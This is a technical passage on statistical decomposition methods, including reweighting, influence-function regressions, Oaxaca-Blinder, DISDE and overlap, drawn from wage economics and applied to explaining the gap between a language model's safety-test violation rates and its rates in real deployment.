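For unions, they reweighted the 1988 workers. Among men with 12 years of schooling and 10 to 30 years of experience, 47% were union members in 1979 and 35% in 1988. To restore the 1979 share, each union member in the 1988 sample gets a weight of 0.47/0.35, or 1.34, and each nonunion man gets 0.53/0.65, or 0.82. The full study used a probit model to estimate these probabilities for every combination of the other attributes. The resulting distribution shows what wages would have been with 1979's union membership and 1988's pay for union and nonunion workers.

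The minimum wage needed a different treatment because it is not a characteristic of individual workers. Its real value fell by 27% over the period. The researchers replaced the part of the 1988 distribution at or below the 1979 minimum with the corresponding part of the 1979 distribution, adjusted for changes in the workforce. They assumed that the minimum wage does not affect the number of jobs or wages above the minimum.

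The table shows how much of the rise in inequality they attributed to each factor. The outcome is the logarithm of the hourly wage, so differences in it represent proportional differences in wages.

| Measure of inequality | Rise, 1979–88 | Minimum wage | Unions | Other attributes | Supply and demand | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, standard deviation | 0.072 | 25% | 14% | 14% | 22% | 24% |
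| Men, 10th percentile to median | 0.076 | 66% | −26% | 50% | 11% | −1% |
| Men, median to 90th percentile | 0.119 | 0% | 34% | 2% | 27% | 38% |
| Women, standard deviation | 0.090 | 30% | 3% | 26% | 19% | 21% |
| Women, 10th percentile to median | 0.243 | 62% | −4% | 32% | −5% | 15% |
| Women, median to 90th percentile | 0.085 | −3% | 17% | 7% | 56% | 23% |

The rows for men show why one summary number is not enough. The decline of unions accounts for only 14% of the increase in the standard deviation, but it accounts for a third of the widening in the upper half of the distribution, and it narrowed the lower half. Unions had raised the wages of many less-skilled men toward the middle, so as membership fell, the middle moved down, closer to the bottom and further from the top. The minimum wage had a large effect on the lower half and almost none on the upper half.

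These percentages depend on the order in which the factors change. When the researchers reversed the order, so that supply and demand came first and the minimum wage last, the union share of the rise in men's standard deviation went from 14% to 21%. Unions and the minimum wage together accounted for about 38%, compared with 39% before, which implies that the minimum wage's share fell from 25% to roughly 17%. It fell because, with 1979 labor demand, fewer workers in 1988 would have earned little enough for the minimum wage to affect them. The unexplained part was the same in both orders.

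The choice of minimum-wage cutoff mattered even more. The federal minimum in 1979 was $2.90, but the researchers set the cutoff at $3.00 because an unusual number of workers earned exactly that. With a cutoff of $2.90, the minimum wage explains 10% of the rise in the men's standard deviation instead of 25%, and 15% of the women's instead of 30%. Its effect on the lower half of the distribution is less sensitive to the cutoff, at 44% for men and 49% for women.

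### Regressions for quantiles and distributions

Suppose users hold longer conversations than testers did and ask about different topics. Reweighting gives the total effect of this new mix on the 90th percentile of harm, but the separate contributions of length and topic depend on which one the analyst changes first. Linear regression avoids this problem for averages because the covariate part is a sum with one term per covariate. *Unconditional Quantile Regressions* (Firpo, Fortin and Lemieux, 2009) extends this approach to other statistics.

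They replace each outcome with a number whose average equals the statistic, and then run an ordinary regression. For the quantile $q$ below which a fraction τ of outcomes lie, this number is the *recentered influence function*:

$$
\text{RIF}(y) = q + \frac{\tau - \mathbf{1}\{y \le q\}}{f(q)} ,
$$

where the indicator is 1 if the outcome is at or below q and 0 otherwise, and $f(q)$ is the density of outcomes at q. The function takes only two values, so the regression is really about which covariates make an outcome more likely to exceed q. Dividing by the density converts a change in that probability into a change in the quantile. Suppose the 90th percentile of harm is 7 and the density there is 0.05 per point. If longer conversations raise the share of responses above 7 from 10% to 11%, the 90th percentile has to rise by about 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 points to leave 10% above it again.

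Firpo, Fortin and Lemieux (2018), in *Decomposing Wage Distributions Using Recentered Influence Function Regressions*, combine this with reweighting. They first use reweighting to calculate the totals for the covariate and conditional parts. They then fit a regression to the evaluation cases and multiply each covariate's coefficient by the difference in its average to get its contribution to the covariate part. These contributions don't depend on the order in which the covariates are considered. For the conditional part, they compare the deployment coefficients with those from the *reweighted* evaluation sample, because coefficients from the original sample could differ just because it has a different mix of cases.

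The formula is an approximation based on the density at the current quantile, so it works well for small changes in the mix but may work badly for large ones. When it works badly, the contributions don't add up to the total from reweighting. Firpo and colleagues advise always reporting the difference. This error could be substantial for a safety test, because the mix often changes a great deal between evaluation and deployment.

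Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Melly (2009), in *Inference on Counterfactual Distributions*, model the conditional distribution itself. Their *distribution regression* fits a separate yes-or-no regression for each threshold y, predicting from X whether the outcome is at or below y. The analyst fits these regressions to the evaluation cases, applies them to the deployment covariates, and averages:

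$$
\hat F_C(y) = \frac{1}{n_D}\sum_{i \in D} \Lambda\!\left(x_i^\top \hat\beta_E(y)\right) ,
$$

where Λ is a function, such as the logistic, that turns any number into a probability. Repeating this over a grid of thresholds traces out the whole counterfactual distribution. Each threshold has its own coefficients, so a covariate can make mild harm more likely without affecting severe harm. The method also handles outcomes that take only a few values, such as scores from 0 to 10, for which the density in the influence function has no clear meaning.

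When the covariates are categories and the models include every combination of them, distribution regression and reweighting give identical results. With many covariates they can differ, because distribution regression requires a good model of outcomes, while reweighting requires a good model of which population a case comes from. Chernozhukov and colleagues also derived confidence bands that cover an entire curve at once. They applied their methods to the wage changes that DiNardo and colleagues had studied, adding standard errors, and confirmed that the minimum wage played an important role but found only a minor role for unions.

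Later work suggests a larger role for unions. Fortin, Lemieux and Lloyd (2021), in *Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages*, used distribution regression to drop the 1996 study's assumption that pay for a given kind of worker does not depend on how many workers belong to unions. Nonunion employers may raise pay to discourage their staff from organizing, so a decline in unions can lower nonunion wages too. The gap between the median and the 90th percentile of men's wages grew from 1979 to 2017, and allowing for this effect doubled the share of that growth attributed to the decline in unions, from 20% to 40%. The evidence is suggestive rather than decisive, because the study had no good natural experiment and relied on differences in union membership between states and industries. Reweighting in general depends on the same kind of assumption, that the outcomes for each kind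 of case stay the same when the mix changes.

### Oaxaca-Blinder as a reweighting method

Regression and reweighting look like rival ways to reach the counterfactual mean, but Kline (2011), in *Oaxaca-Blinder as a Reweighting Estimator*, showed that the first is a case of the second. A least-squares prediction is always a weighted sum of the outcomes used to fit the line. The Oaxaca-Blinder counterfactual is therefore a weighted average of evaluation outcomes, and with a single covariate the weights are

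$$
\tilde w(x) = 1 + \frac{(\mu_D - \mu_E)(x - \mu_E)}{\sigma_E^2} ,
$$

where $\mu_D$ and $\mu_E$ are the covariate's averages and $\sigma_E^2$ is its variance in evaluation. If x is 1 for high-risk requests and 0 for ordinary ones, the averages are 0.1 and 0.6 and the variance is 0.24. The formula then gives 1/6 and 2.25, the same weights as before.

With a covariate that takes more values, the two sets of weights usually differ, because $\tilde w$ must be linear in the covariate and the true weights need not be. Suppose test prompts are spread evenly over five levels of severity, from 1 to 5, and the average severity in deployment is 1.5. The regression's weights are then 2.5, 1.75, 1, 0.25 and −0.5. They reproduce the deployment average but give the most severe prompts a negative weight. This may do little harm to an average when outcomes are close to linear in severity, but it can give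 a distribution a negative share of catastrophic responses.

The equivalence also means that the Oaxaca-Blinder counterfactual is *doubly robust*. It is correct in large samples if either the outcomes or the true weights are linear in the covariates.

Kline tested Oaxaca-Blinder on a job-training program that had been evaluated in a randomized experiment, where participants later earned $1,794 more than the control group. Compared with poor and recently unemployed men from a general survey, the same participants earned $635 *less*. The conference version, *Blinder-Oaxaca as a Reweighting Estimator*, reports that adjusting for background and earlier earnings gave a gain of $1,701 with Oaxaca-Blinder and $1,440 with weights from a logistic regression. Both methods removed most of the bias. Oaxaca-Blinder came closer to the experimental result, but with standard errors of about $850, that is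 little reason to prefer it.

### Combining a model of outcomes with weights

An analyst can get the same double protection with more flexible models by fitting both explicitly. Let $\hat m_E(x)$ be a model of outcomes in evaluation and $\hat w(x)$ the estimated weights. The combined estimate of the counterfactual mean is

$$
\hat\theta = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n_D}\sum_{i\in D}\hat m_E(x_i)}_{\text{predictions for deployment cases}}
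+ \underbrace{\frac{1}{n_E}\sum_{i\in E}\hat w(x_i)\bigl(y_i - \hat m_E(x_i)\bigr)}_{\text{correction from evaluation cases}} .
$$

The second term measures the model's prediction errors on evaluation cases, where the true outcomes are available, reweighted to match the mix of cases in deployment.

Suppose the outcome model for the worked example predicts violation rates of 4% for high-risk requests and 2% for ordinary ones, when the true rates are 5% and 1%. Its predictions for the deployment mix average 2.2%. On evaluation cases, it is 1 point too low for high-risk requests and 1 point too high for ordinary ones. With the right weights, the correction is 0.6 × 1/6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2.25 × 1 = −0.8 points, which brings the estimate to the true 1.4%. If instead the model is right and the weights are wrong, the model's errors average zero for each kind of request, so the estimate is still correct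 whatever the weights are.

When the model and the weights are both wrong, the error in the combined estimate is the product of their errors, averaged over the evaluation cases. With the same poor model and slightly wrong weights of 0.25 and 2.125, the combined estimate is 1.5%, compared with 2.2% from the model alone and 1.6% from the weights alone. The product is much smaller than either error when both are small, but it is still large when both are large. Replacing the outcome with an indicator for whether harm exceeds some score gives the same protection for the tail of a distribution.

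This property lets analysts use machine learning for both models and still get valid confidence intervals. The errors of flexible models shrink slowly as the sample grows, and they would normally outweigh the sampling noise in the final estimate. But if each model's error shrinks faster than the fourth root of the sample size grows, the product of the two errors shrinks faster than the noise. *Double machine learning*, a procedure from 2018, combines such an estimate with *cross-fitting*, in which the analyst fits the models on one part of the data and computes the estimate on another, so that overfitting does not carry over to the estimate.

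Flachaire and Picard adapted the procedure to decompositions and found that the right formula depends on the reference. If the reference is one population's outcomes, or a fixed mixture of the two, outcome models must be fitted separately for each population. Neumark's reference comes from the combined sample and requires a single model of that sample. If the models don't match the reference, small errors in them no longer cancel. In Flachaire and Picard's simulations, the mismatched estimate still approached the true value as the sample grew, but more slowly than the confidence interval narrowed, so the interval missed the true value increasingly often. A developer who uses evaluation as the reference needs only the evaluation outcome model and the weights, as in the formula above.

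## What can be compared when the two populations barely overlap?

Outcome models and weights both depend on *overlap*, the condition that values of X found in one population also occur in the other. In another hypothetical example, 20% of requests after release are agent tasks, in which the model uses tools over many steps, and the test contained none. The other requests keep the same proportions as in the earlier example.

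| Kind of request | Share in evaluation | Violation rate in evaluation | Share in deployment | Violation rate in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 60% | 5% | 8% | 8% |
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 72% | 2% |
| Agent task | 0% | unknown | 20% | 10% |
| All requests | 100% | 3.4% | 100% | 4.1% |

The gap is +0.7 points, but nobody can compute its two parts without knowing the violation rate the model would have had on agent tasks under test conditions. If that rate is a%, the counterfactual mean is 0.08 × 5 + 0.72 × 1 + 0.20 × a, or about 1.1 + 0.2a percent. The conditional part is then +2.8 points if the rate is 1% and +1.0 if it is 10%. The test results fit both rates equally well, and testing more high-risk and ordinary requests would not help tell them apart.

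When evaluation is the reference, evaluation prompts with no counterpart in deployment are not a problem. The analyst needs only one counterfactual, so overlap has to hold in only one direction, as Flachaire and Picard note for decompositions generally. If the test includes attacks that no real user attempts, those prompts get a weight of zero.

### How regression and reweighting fail

A regression fills in the missing rate with no indication that it is extrapolating. Suppose X is the number of turns in a conversation, and the violation rate rises steadily from 1.2% to 2% over the one to five turns the test covers. A straight line then predicts 9% at 40 turns, but a curve that levels off at 2% might fit the test data about as well. The two predictions differ by 7 points, and any error in the one chosen becomes part of the conditional part.

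Poor overlap is a large problem in pay-gap studies. Strittmatter and Wunsch (2021), in *The Gender Pay Gap Revisited with Big Data*, used records of more than 1.7 million Swiss employees. They found that 89% of women in the private sector and 70% in the public sector had no comparable men on at least one recorded determinant of wages. Restricting the estimates to comparable people lowered the unexplained gap by 6% to 50%, depending on the method and on how strict the restriction was. Some of that drop may come from removing bad extrapolations, and some from studying a different group of women.

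Reweighting fails in a different way because the test has no agent tasks to count more heavily. The weighted sample represents only the other 80% of traffic, and it gives a violation rate of 1.4% with no sign that anything is missing. If the test included one agent task among 1,000 requests, that task's weight would be 0.20/0.001 = 200. The reweighted violation rate would then be about 1% if the model behaved well on that task and about 21% if it did not.

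### Effective sample size

Statisticians measure this loss of information with the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision:

$$
n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} .
$$

In the section on reweighting, six of the ten evaluation responses were high-risk, with a weight of 1/6 each, and four were ordinary, with a weight of 2.25 each. The weights add up to 10 and their squares to about 20.4, so reweighting reduces the effective sample size from 10 to 100/20.4, or about 4.9. If nine of the ten had been high-risk, each would have a weight of 1/9 and the one ordinary response a weight of 9, giving an effective sample size of about 1.2. For the 1,000 requests with one agent task, the effective sample size is about 24.

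The formula comes from survey statistics and assumes the weights are unrelated to the outcome, as *balance* (2023), a paper on survey-weighting software, explains. If agent tasks are also unusually likely to lead to violations, 24 is too high.

A regression's implicit weights cause the same loss of information. *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) extends the formula to negative weights by using their absolute values. With the regression weights from the severity example (2.5, 1.75, 1, 0.25 and −0.5), the five prompts have an effective sample size of about 3.4.

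A developer also needs some idea of when the effective sample size is too small. In *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, Tigre and Souto (2026) propose thresholds for a related problem, in which companies use language models to simulate consumers and want the results to match their real customers. They treat an effective sample size above 10% of the actual one as adequate and below 1% as a reason to give up on reweighting. At the 1% threshold, a panel of 10,000 simulated consumers has an effective sample size of 100. These are rules of thumb, and 1% of a million cases is still 10,000, which may be enough to estimate an average.

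Tigre and Souto also warn that the effective sample size can be high even when overlap is almost zero, because the formula depends only on how *unequal* the weights are. If no test prompt resembles real traffic, a domain classifier may give all of them the same tiny weight, and ten weights of 0.001 have an effective sample size of 10. They therefore also check the classifier, and do not proceed if its AUC exceeds 0.95. The AUC is the probability that, given one random case from each population, the classifier ranks the two in the correct order.

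### Dropping cases, or giving them their own term

The standard response to extreme weights is *trimming*, which means dropping cases that have too few counterparts in the other population. Trimming makes estimates more stable, but *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) describes the bias it introduces as fundamental. For decompositions, Flachaire and Picard show that dropping people without counterparts has the same effect on the unexplained part as assuming that they face no unexplained difference. In the example, a developer who trimmed the agent tasks would in effect assume that the model behaves on them the same way it would have in testing.

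Another option is to keep the unmatched cases and count them separately. Strittmatter and Wunsch used a matching method by Hugo Ñopo that does this for wages. It compares men and women only where both occur, then adds a term for how much more the unmatched men earn than the matched men, and a similar term for women. *Detailed Gender Wage Gap Decompositions* (2024) illustrates the method with male professional football players, who have no female counterparts in the data.

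### The DISDE method

Cai and colleagues apply a similar idea to the errors of prediction models. Their method, distribution shift decomposition (DISDE), does not sort cases into matched and unmatched. It constructs a *shared distribution* of X that gives the most weight to kinds of cases that are common in both populations:

$$
s(x) \propto \frac{p_E(x)\,p_D(x)}{p_E(x)+p_D(x)} ,
$$

where the symbol ∝ means that the analyst rescales the values so that they add up to 1. In the example, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.08/0.68 = 0.071 for high-risk requests, 0.4 × 0.72/1.12 = 0.257 for ordinary ones, and zero for agent tasks. After rescaling, the shared distribution is 22% high-risk and 78% ordinary.

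The gap then splits into three terms:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{gap} &= \underbrace{\sum_x s(x)\,m_E(x) - \sum_x p_E(x)\,m_E(x)}_{\text{covariate shift, evaluation to shared}} \\
&\quad + \underbrace{\sum_x s(x)\,\bigl(m_D(x) - m_E(x)\bigr)}_{\text{conditional shift on shared cases}} \\
&\quad + \underbrace{\sum_x p_D(x)\,m_D(x) - \sum_x s(x)\,m_D(x)}_{\text{covariate shift, shared to deployment}}
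\end{aligned}
$$

Each sum uses a population's outcomes only for the kinds of cases that population contains, so the unknown rate a never appears. The violation rate goes from 3.4% in evaluation to 1.9% for the shared mix at evaluation rates, then to 3.3% for the shared mix at deployment rates, and then to 4.1% in deployment. The three terms are therefore −1.5, +1.4 and +0.8 points.

This split also treats the two populations alike, since swapping their labels only reverses the sign of each term. The analyst therefore doesn't have to choose a reference population, and the main choice left is how to define "shared".

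Cai and colleagues estimate the terms as follows:

1. Compute the average outcome in each population.
2. Combine the two samples and train a domain classifier on X. Let π(x) be its estimated probability that a case comes from deployment, and let α be the share of the combined sample that does.
3. Give each evaluation case the weight π/[(1−α)π + α(1−π)] and each deployment case the weight (1−π)/[(1−α)π + α(1−π)].
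4. Compute the weighted average outcome in each population, which estimates the two middle figures.
5. Subtract each of the four averages from the next.

With samples of equal size, the weight of an evaluation case is proportional to π, the estimated probability that it came from deployment, and the weight of a deployment case is proportional to 1 − π. A case therefore counts most when the classifier assigns it to the wrong population with high probability. These weights are bounded, unlike those in ordinary reweighting. An evaluation case with π = 0.99 would get 99 times the weight of one with π = 0.5 under ordinary reweighting, but here it gets about twice the weight.

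The paper uses cross-fitting for the classifier and recommends the bootstrap for confidence intervals. The bootstrap repeats the estimate on many samples drawn with replacement from the data and measures how much the results vary. The paper proves that a variant using random halves of the data is valid in large samples, and reports that the ordinary bootstrap gave similar standard errors. The proof assumes that the true π(x) stays away from 0 and 1, so it does not strictly cover cases like the agent tasks, which certainly come from deployment.

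### What each term suggests doing

If the evaluation-to-shared term is large, deployment has more of the difficult cases that evaluation already contains. Cai and colleagues suggest refitting the model with those cases weighted more heavily. If the conditional term is large, the developer needs new labels from deployment or better covariates, as in their employment example. If the shared-to-deployment term is large, the model does badly on cases that evaluation rarely or never contained, and the developer needs to collect such cases and train on them.

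The boundary between the two covariate terms is somewhat arbitrary, as the researchers acknowledge, and a single term can combine effects that partly cancel. In the example, the shared-to-deployment term of +0.8 is the sum of +2.0 points from agent tasks and −1.2 points from the smaller shares of the other two kinds. A developer should therefore check which inputs contribute to a term before choosing a remedy.

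Two experiments from the 2023 paper show how the terms can guide that decision. Both again used an employment model trained on 2018 American census data. The researchers deliberately biased the training data toward people aged 25 or under, expecting their employment status to be easy to predict because most are still in school. They used held-out cases from this biased sample as the evaluation population, then applied the model to the general population.

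| | Only people up to 25 | People up to 25 over-sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation-to-shared term, points of error (standard error) | 0.23 (0.38) | 2.03 (0.79) |
| Conditional term | −0.01 (0.43) | 0.27 (0.97) |
| Shared-to-deployment term | 17.21 (0.33) | 5.15 (0.64) |
| Remedy tried | New data from all ages | Reweighting the existing data |
| Accuracy on the general population, before and after | 66% → 73% | 69% → 80% |

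In both experiments the conditional term was indistinguishable from zero, which is correct because the researchers had changed only the age mix. When the training data included no one over 25, nearly all the loss fell in the shared-to-deployment term, and reweighting could not have supplied the missing older people. The researchers also found that the domain classifier relied most on age, so a developer would know whom to survey.

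The over-sampling result is less clear-cut. Cai and colleagues take the larger evaluation-to-shared term as a sign that reweighting may be enough, and reweighting worked very well. But the shared-to-deployment term was still more than twice as large, so a developer who acted on the largest term would have collected new data. A better sign that reweighting could work was that the training data included people of all ages, which a developer can check directly. The two final accuracies also can't be used to rank the remedies, because each remedy started from a different sample.

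These results illustrate the method on a small task with a known, artificial bias, but they provide little evidence of how often it would lead to the right decision elsewhere. Cai and colleagues have since published the method in *Operations Research*.

### The cost of comparing only shared cases

The conditional term describes only the shared cases. In the experiment without older people, a value of −0.01 means that outcomes given X were stable among people up to 25. It provides no information about people over 25. If their characteristics had been related to employment differently where the training data came from, no calculation on these data could have revealed it.

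The shared-to-deployment term includes such differences, although it is named only for covariates. In the example, agent tasks have a 10% violation rate in deployment. These tasks may be intrinsically harder, or something about real use, such as a badly configured tool, may have made the model behave worse than it would have in a test. DISDE counts the effect as covariate shift in both cases. A small conditional term is therefore reassuring only if the shared cases make up much of the traffic.

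The shared cases can also be unlike either population. In a supplement to the paper, Cai and colleagues compare people aged 25 or under with people aged 18 or over, so the shared cases are roughly ages 18 to 25. Employment is easy to predict for children, who rarely have jobs, and harder for young adults, who may or may not be in school. The model was less accurate on the shared group than on either full population. The two covariate terms had opposite signs, and the conditional term came from the ages where the model did worst.

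Other definitions of "shared" can change the answer. For samples of equal size, the formula above gives the same population as *overlap weights* in causal inference. *Estimating the average treatment effect under limited overlap via Polynomial Approximation* (2026) lists these weights alongside a more general family, called beta weights, and several kinds of trimming. Cai and colleagues tried several alternatives, and the table applies two of them to the hypothetical example, where the model does 3 points worse in deployment on high-risk requests and 1 point worse on ordinary ones.

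| Shared distribution proportional to | High-risk share | Conditional term |
|---|---|---|
| $p_E p_D/(p_E+p_D)$ | 22% | +1.4 |
| The smaller of $p_E$ and $p_D$ | 17% | +1.3 |
| $p_E+p_D$, dropping kinds over 10 times as common in one population | 38% | +1.8 |
| $p_E+p_D$, dropping kinds over 6 times as common in one population | 0% | +1.0 |

High-risk requests are 7.5 times as common in evaluation, so a small change in the cutoff determines whether they are counted at all. Cai and colleagues advise against definitions with a cutoff for this reason. In their experiments, the two smooth definitions led to similar conclusions. They also derived the shared distribution with the lowest worst-case variance, but rejected it because it did not reflect the known change in age mix in the over-sampling experiment.

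All of these populations can be hard to describe. *A framework for causal inference in the presence of extreme inverse probability* (2020) observes that researchers cannot always describe the patients left after trimming succinctly to a layperson. "The model does 1.4 points worse on the shared population" has the same problem. A developer can make this result more concrete by reporting what the shared population contains, here 22% high-risk requests, 78% ordinary ones and no agent tasks.

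### Test suites and real traffic

Overlap becomes harder to achieve as the analyst records more about each case. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, study *strict overlap*, which requires every case to have at least a probability η of coming from each population. They show that no classifier can then identify a case's population with accuracy above 1 − η. For strict overlap to hold as the analyst adds covariates, each new one must on average add almost no further information about which population a case comes from.

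The wording of a conversation amounts to thousands of covariates. GPT-5.2 successfully labeled evaluation records in the study by Williams and colleagues, which suggests that many of these covariates reveal a test. Suppose a classifier separates test prompts from an equal number of real requests with 99% accuracy. Strict overlap then requires η to be at most 1%, so some inputs must be at least 99 times as common in one population as in the other. The two distributions can also share at most 2% of their mass, because even the best possible classifier has an error rate equal to half the shared mass.

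If only 20 of 1,000 test prompts fell in the region the two populations share, a violation rate of 2% would produce an average of less than one violation among them. DISDE would still return three numbers, but the conditional term would be almost pure noise and would describe only the few test prompts that look like real requests.

Applying these results to language-model testing is an inference, because D'Amour and colleagues wrote about treatment and control groups, and Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on census records and satellite images. A developer would have to measure how much a particular test suite overlaps with real traffic.

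Overlap also depends on which covariates the developer includes in X. Two populations with no wording in common may overlap well on topic, length and severity. Cai and colleagues warn against including a dataset identifier, because it has a different value in each population and leaves nothing to compare. A feature that appears only in test prompts, such as the same fictional company in all of them, also acts as an identifier. Leaving it out restores the overlap, but if the model responds to that feature, the effect then counts toward the conditional part of the gap.

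A developer can also create overlap when designing the test. Williams and colleagues did this by running a new model on the openings of earlier real conversations, so the test inputs were worded much like real ones. Overlap is still missing for new kinds of use, such as agent tasks that no one had asked an earlier model to do.

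## When does the split identify a cause, and what do unrecorded covariates do to it?

Overlap lets an analyst calculate both parts of a gap, but it doesn't determine what they mean. In the first worked example, covariate shift contributed −2.0 points to the change in the violation rate and conditional shift +1.2 points. A developer could base claims of very different strength on these figures.

| Claim | Example | What it requires |
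|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Weighted by the deployment mix, violation rates were 1.2 points higher in deployment than in testing | Shares and rates for each kind of request, and overlap |
| Counterfactual mean | Under test conditions, the model would have violated the policy on 1.4% of the requests users really sent | Overlap, requests of the same recorded kind that are alike in other relevant ways, and outcomes that don't change with the mix |
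| Effect of an intervention | Limiting the length of conversations would lower the violation rate | A record of whatever affects both length and violations, and users who don't work around the limit |

The arithmetic holds regardless of what caused the numbers. The other two claims describe situations that nobody observed, so they can be wrong even when every average is exact.

### The assumptions behind the counterfactual mean

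Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo (2010), in *Decomposition Methods in Economics*, complain that most papers on decomposition go straight to estimation without saying what they are trying to identify. They write each outcome as a function of recorded characteristics X and unrecorded ones ε:

$$
Y = m_g(X, \varepsilon), \qquad g = E \text{ or } D .
$$

Two populations can differ in the function, in the distribution of X, or in the distribution of ε. Fortin and colleagues prove that the conditional part reflects only the difference between the functions if three assumptions hold:

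- *Overlap.* No value of X or ε occurs in only one of the populations. An analyst can check this for X but not for ε.
- *Ignorability.* Among cases with the same X, the unrecorded characteristics have the same distribution in both populations.
- *No general-equilibrium effects.* The outcomes borrowed for the counterfactual would stay the same if the mix of cases really changed.

Ignorability allows ε to be related to X. For example, more educated workers may also be more able, in which case a regression misstates how much education raises pay. The two-part split is still valid if ability and education are related in the same way in both groups. Similarly, high-risk requests may come from more determined users than ordinary requests do. The split is still valid if the users who make high-risk requests are as determined in the test as in deployment, which is doubtful when the test is adversarial.

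The third assumption fails when people react to the change. Suppose a developer discourages high-risk requests after release, so that their share falls from 10% to 5%. At the deployment violation rates of 8% for high-risk requests and 2% for ordinary ones, the overall rate should fall from 2.6% to 2.3%. But users might disguise the missing requests as ordinary ones, and the model might still violate the policy on 8% of them. The overall rate would then stay at 2.6%, and the rate on apparently ordinary requests would rise from 2% to about 2.3%. In Fortin and colleagues' example, the assumption is more plausible when comparing wages in 2005 and 2007 than in 2007 and 2009, a period that spans a recession.

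Under these assumptions, the conditional part with evaluation as the reference is formally the same as an *average treatment effect on the treated*, which is the average effect of a treatment on those who received it. Here the "treatment" is being in deployment. Fortin and colleagues still warn against a causal reading in most wage studies, partly because nobody can assign a worker's race or gender. Model developers, by contrast, can send the same request through both the test setup and the real product.

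### How a missing covariate becomes conditional shift

If ignorability fails, the conditional part includes differences in the unrecorded characteristics. Suppose both high-risk and ordinary requests can be mild or severe, and the developer did not record the severity. The hypothetical rates below reproduce the worked example exactly.

| Request | Violation rate, both populations | Share of its kind in evaluation | Share of its kind in deployment |
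|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk, mild | 2% | 62.5% | 25% |
| High-risk, severe | 10% | 37.5% | 75% |
| Ordinary, mild | 0.5% | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary, severe | 4.5% | 12.5% | 37.5% |

The model behaves identically in testing and in use on every row. But averaging over severity gives rates of 5% in testing and 8% in use for high-risk requests, and 1% and 2% for ordinary ones, so the developer sees a conditional part of +1.2 points. Recording severity would reduce the conditional part to zero and change the covariate part from −2.0 to −0.8 points.

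For an unrecorded covariate U, the general relationship is

$$
\begin{aligned}
m_D(x) - m_E(x) &= \underbrace{\sum_u p_D(u\mid x)\,\bigl[m_D(x,u) - m_E(x,u)\bigr]}_{\text{conditional shift that remains}} \\
&\quad + \underbrace{\sum_u \bigl[p_D(u\mid x) - p_E(u\mid x)\bigr]\,m_E(x,u)}_{\text{hidden covariate shift}} .
\end{aligned}
$$

The second sum can also be negative, and then it hides a real deterioration. Suppose half the high-risk prompts in a test are severe, and the violation rates are 2% on mild prompts and 8% on severe ones. In deployment only a fifth are severe, but the rates rise to 3.5% and 11%. The average is 5% in both populations, so the developer sees no conditional shift, even though the model does worse on both mild and severe prompts.

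Cai and colleagues deliberately created hidden covariate shift in their employment experiment. People in Maryland tend to be more educated than people in West Virginia, and education affects employment, so they left education out of the data. The model they trained on West Virginia data was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. Their DISDE method attributed 6.3 points of the drop to the conditional term, with a standard error of about 1 point, and 0.8 and 1.4 points to the two covariate terms. When they added education and trained a new model, still only on West Virginia data, it was 70% accurate in Maryland.

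Adding one column to the West Virginia data was enough, but an analyst who didn't know how the researchers had built the experiment might have concluded that the labor market works differently in Maryland and paid for a large new survey there. The improvement from adding the column is good evidence that it mattered, but not that it accounts for exactly 6.3 points, because the new model makes different errors from the old one. The analyst would also have had to guess which column to add, since the size of the conditional term doesn't show which one is missing.

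In this experiment, both the split and the model's inputs left out education. But a language model receives the whole prompt, regardless of which covariates the analyst records. Adding severity to X would therefore correct the developer's explanation of the gap without changing the model's behavior.

### Making the populations look alike

The two populations must overlap, but choosing covariates on which they look the same can cause problems, as Cai and colleagues' experiment with satellite images shows. They classified land use, with training images from before 2013 and target images from 2016 onward. They compared standard training with a *domain-adversarial neural network* (DANN), which is trained on labeled old images and unlabeled new ones to find features that predict land use but do not reveal whether an image is old or new.

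For each network, the researchers took X to be the features computed in its next-to-last layer.

| Part of the drop in accuracy, in points | Standard training | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Two covariate terms together | 7.4 | 1.7 |
| Conditional term (standard error 0.4) | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| Total | 7.4 | 7.0 |

DANN greatly reduced the part of the drop explained by differences in the features, as its designers intended. But the total drop barely changed, and DANN was no more accurate on the new images than standard training. Most of the drop had moved into the conditional term.

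A plausible explanation is that some of the information that separates old images from new ones also matters for classifying them. Once the network discards that information, it acts as a missing covariate, and images with the same features can differ in ways that affect the error rate. There is therefore a trade-off between overlap and ignorability. For example, describing requests by broad topic instead of exact wording improves overlap, but requests within a topic may then differ in ways that affect the outcome.

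### Covariates that are consequences of the population

Adding covariates does not always improve a decomposition, because some of them may be results of the difference under study. Martin Huber made this criticism of wage studies in *Causal Pitfalls in the Decomposition of Wage Gaps* (2015). Gender and ethnicity are fixed at or before birth, whereas education, occupation and experience come later and may depend on them. Labor economists who hold these later variables constant are in effect assuming a simple model of *mediation*, in which gender affects wages partly through the recorded covariates and partly in other ways. The explained part is then the effect that passes through the covariates, and the unexplained part is the rest.

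This interpretation requires that nothing else affects both the covariates and wages within each gender. Parents' education is an obvious possible confounder, because it may influence both a child's schooling and later pay. Huber addresses this problem by adjusting for background characteristics already fixed at birth.

Huber and Solovyeva (2020), in *On the Sensitivity of Wage Gap Decompositions*, tested how much such choices matter, using data on 6,658 Americans aged 35 to 43 in 2000. The explained share of the gender wage gap was 27.9% with Oaxaca-Blinder and 37.1% with reweighting. Adjusting for characteristics such as race, religion and parents' education changed the reweighted share only slightly, to 35.2%. It fell to 25.3% when they also accounted for wages being observed only for people in work. Another method, which used the number of young children to correct for who works, gave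 −10.3%, but the standard errors were too large for this estimate to be useful.

Confounding at birth thus made little difference in this sample, but that is weak reassurance because the researchers say their list of background characteristics probably lacks important ones. The difference between 27.9% and 37.1% is not clear evidence against the linear model either, since the explained part has a standard error equal to about 15% of the whole gap under reweighting. The correction for employment has a counterpart in AI testing. If a developer can grade only the conversations of users who agreed to share them, the outcomes may not represent those of other users.

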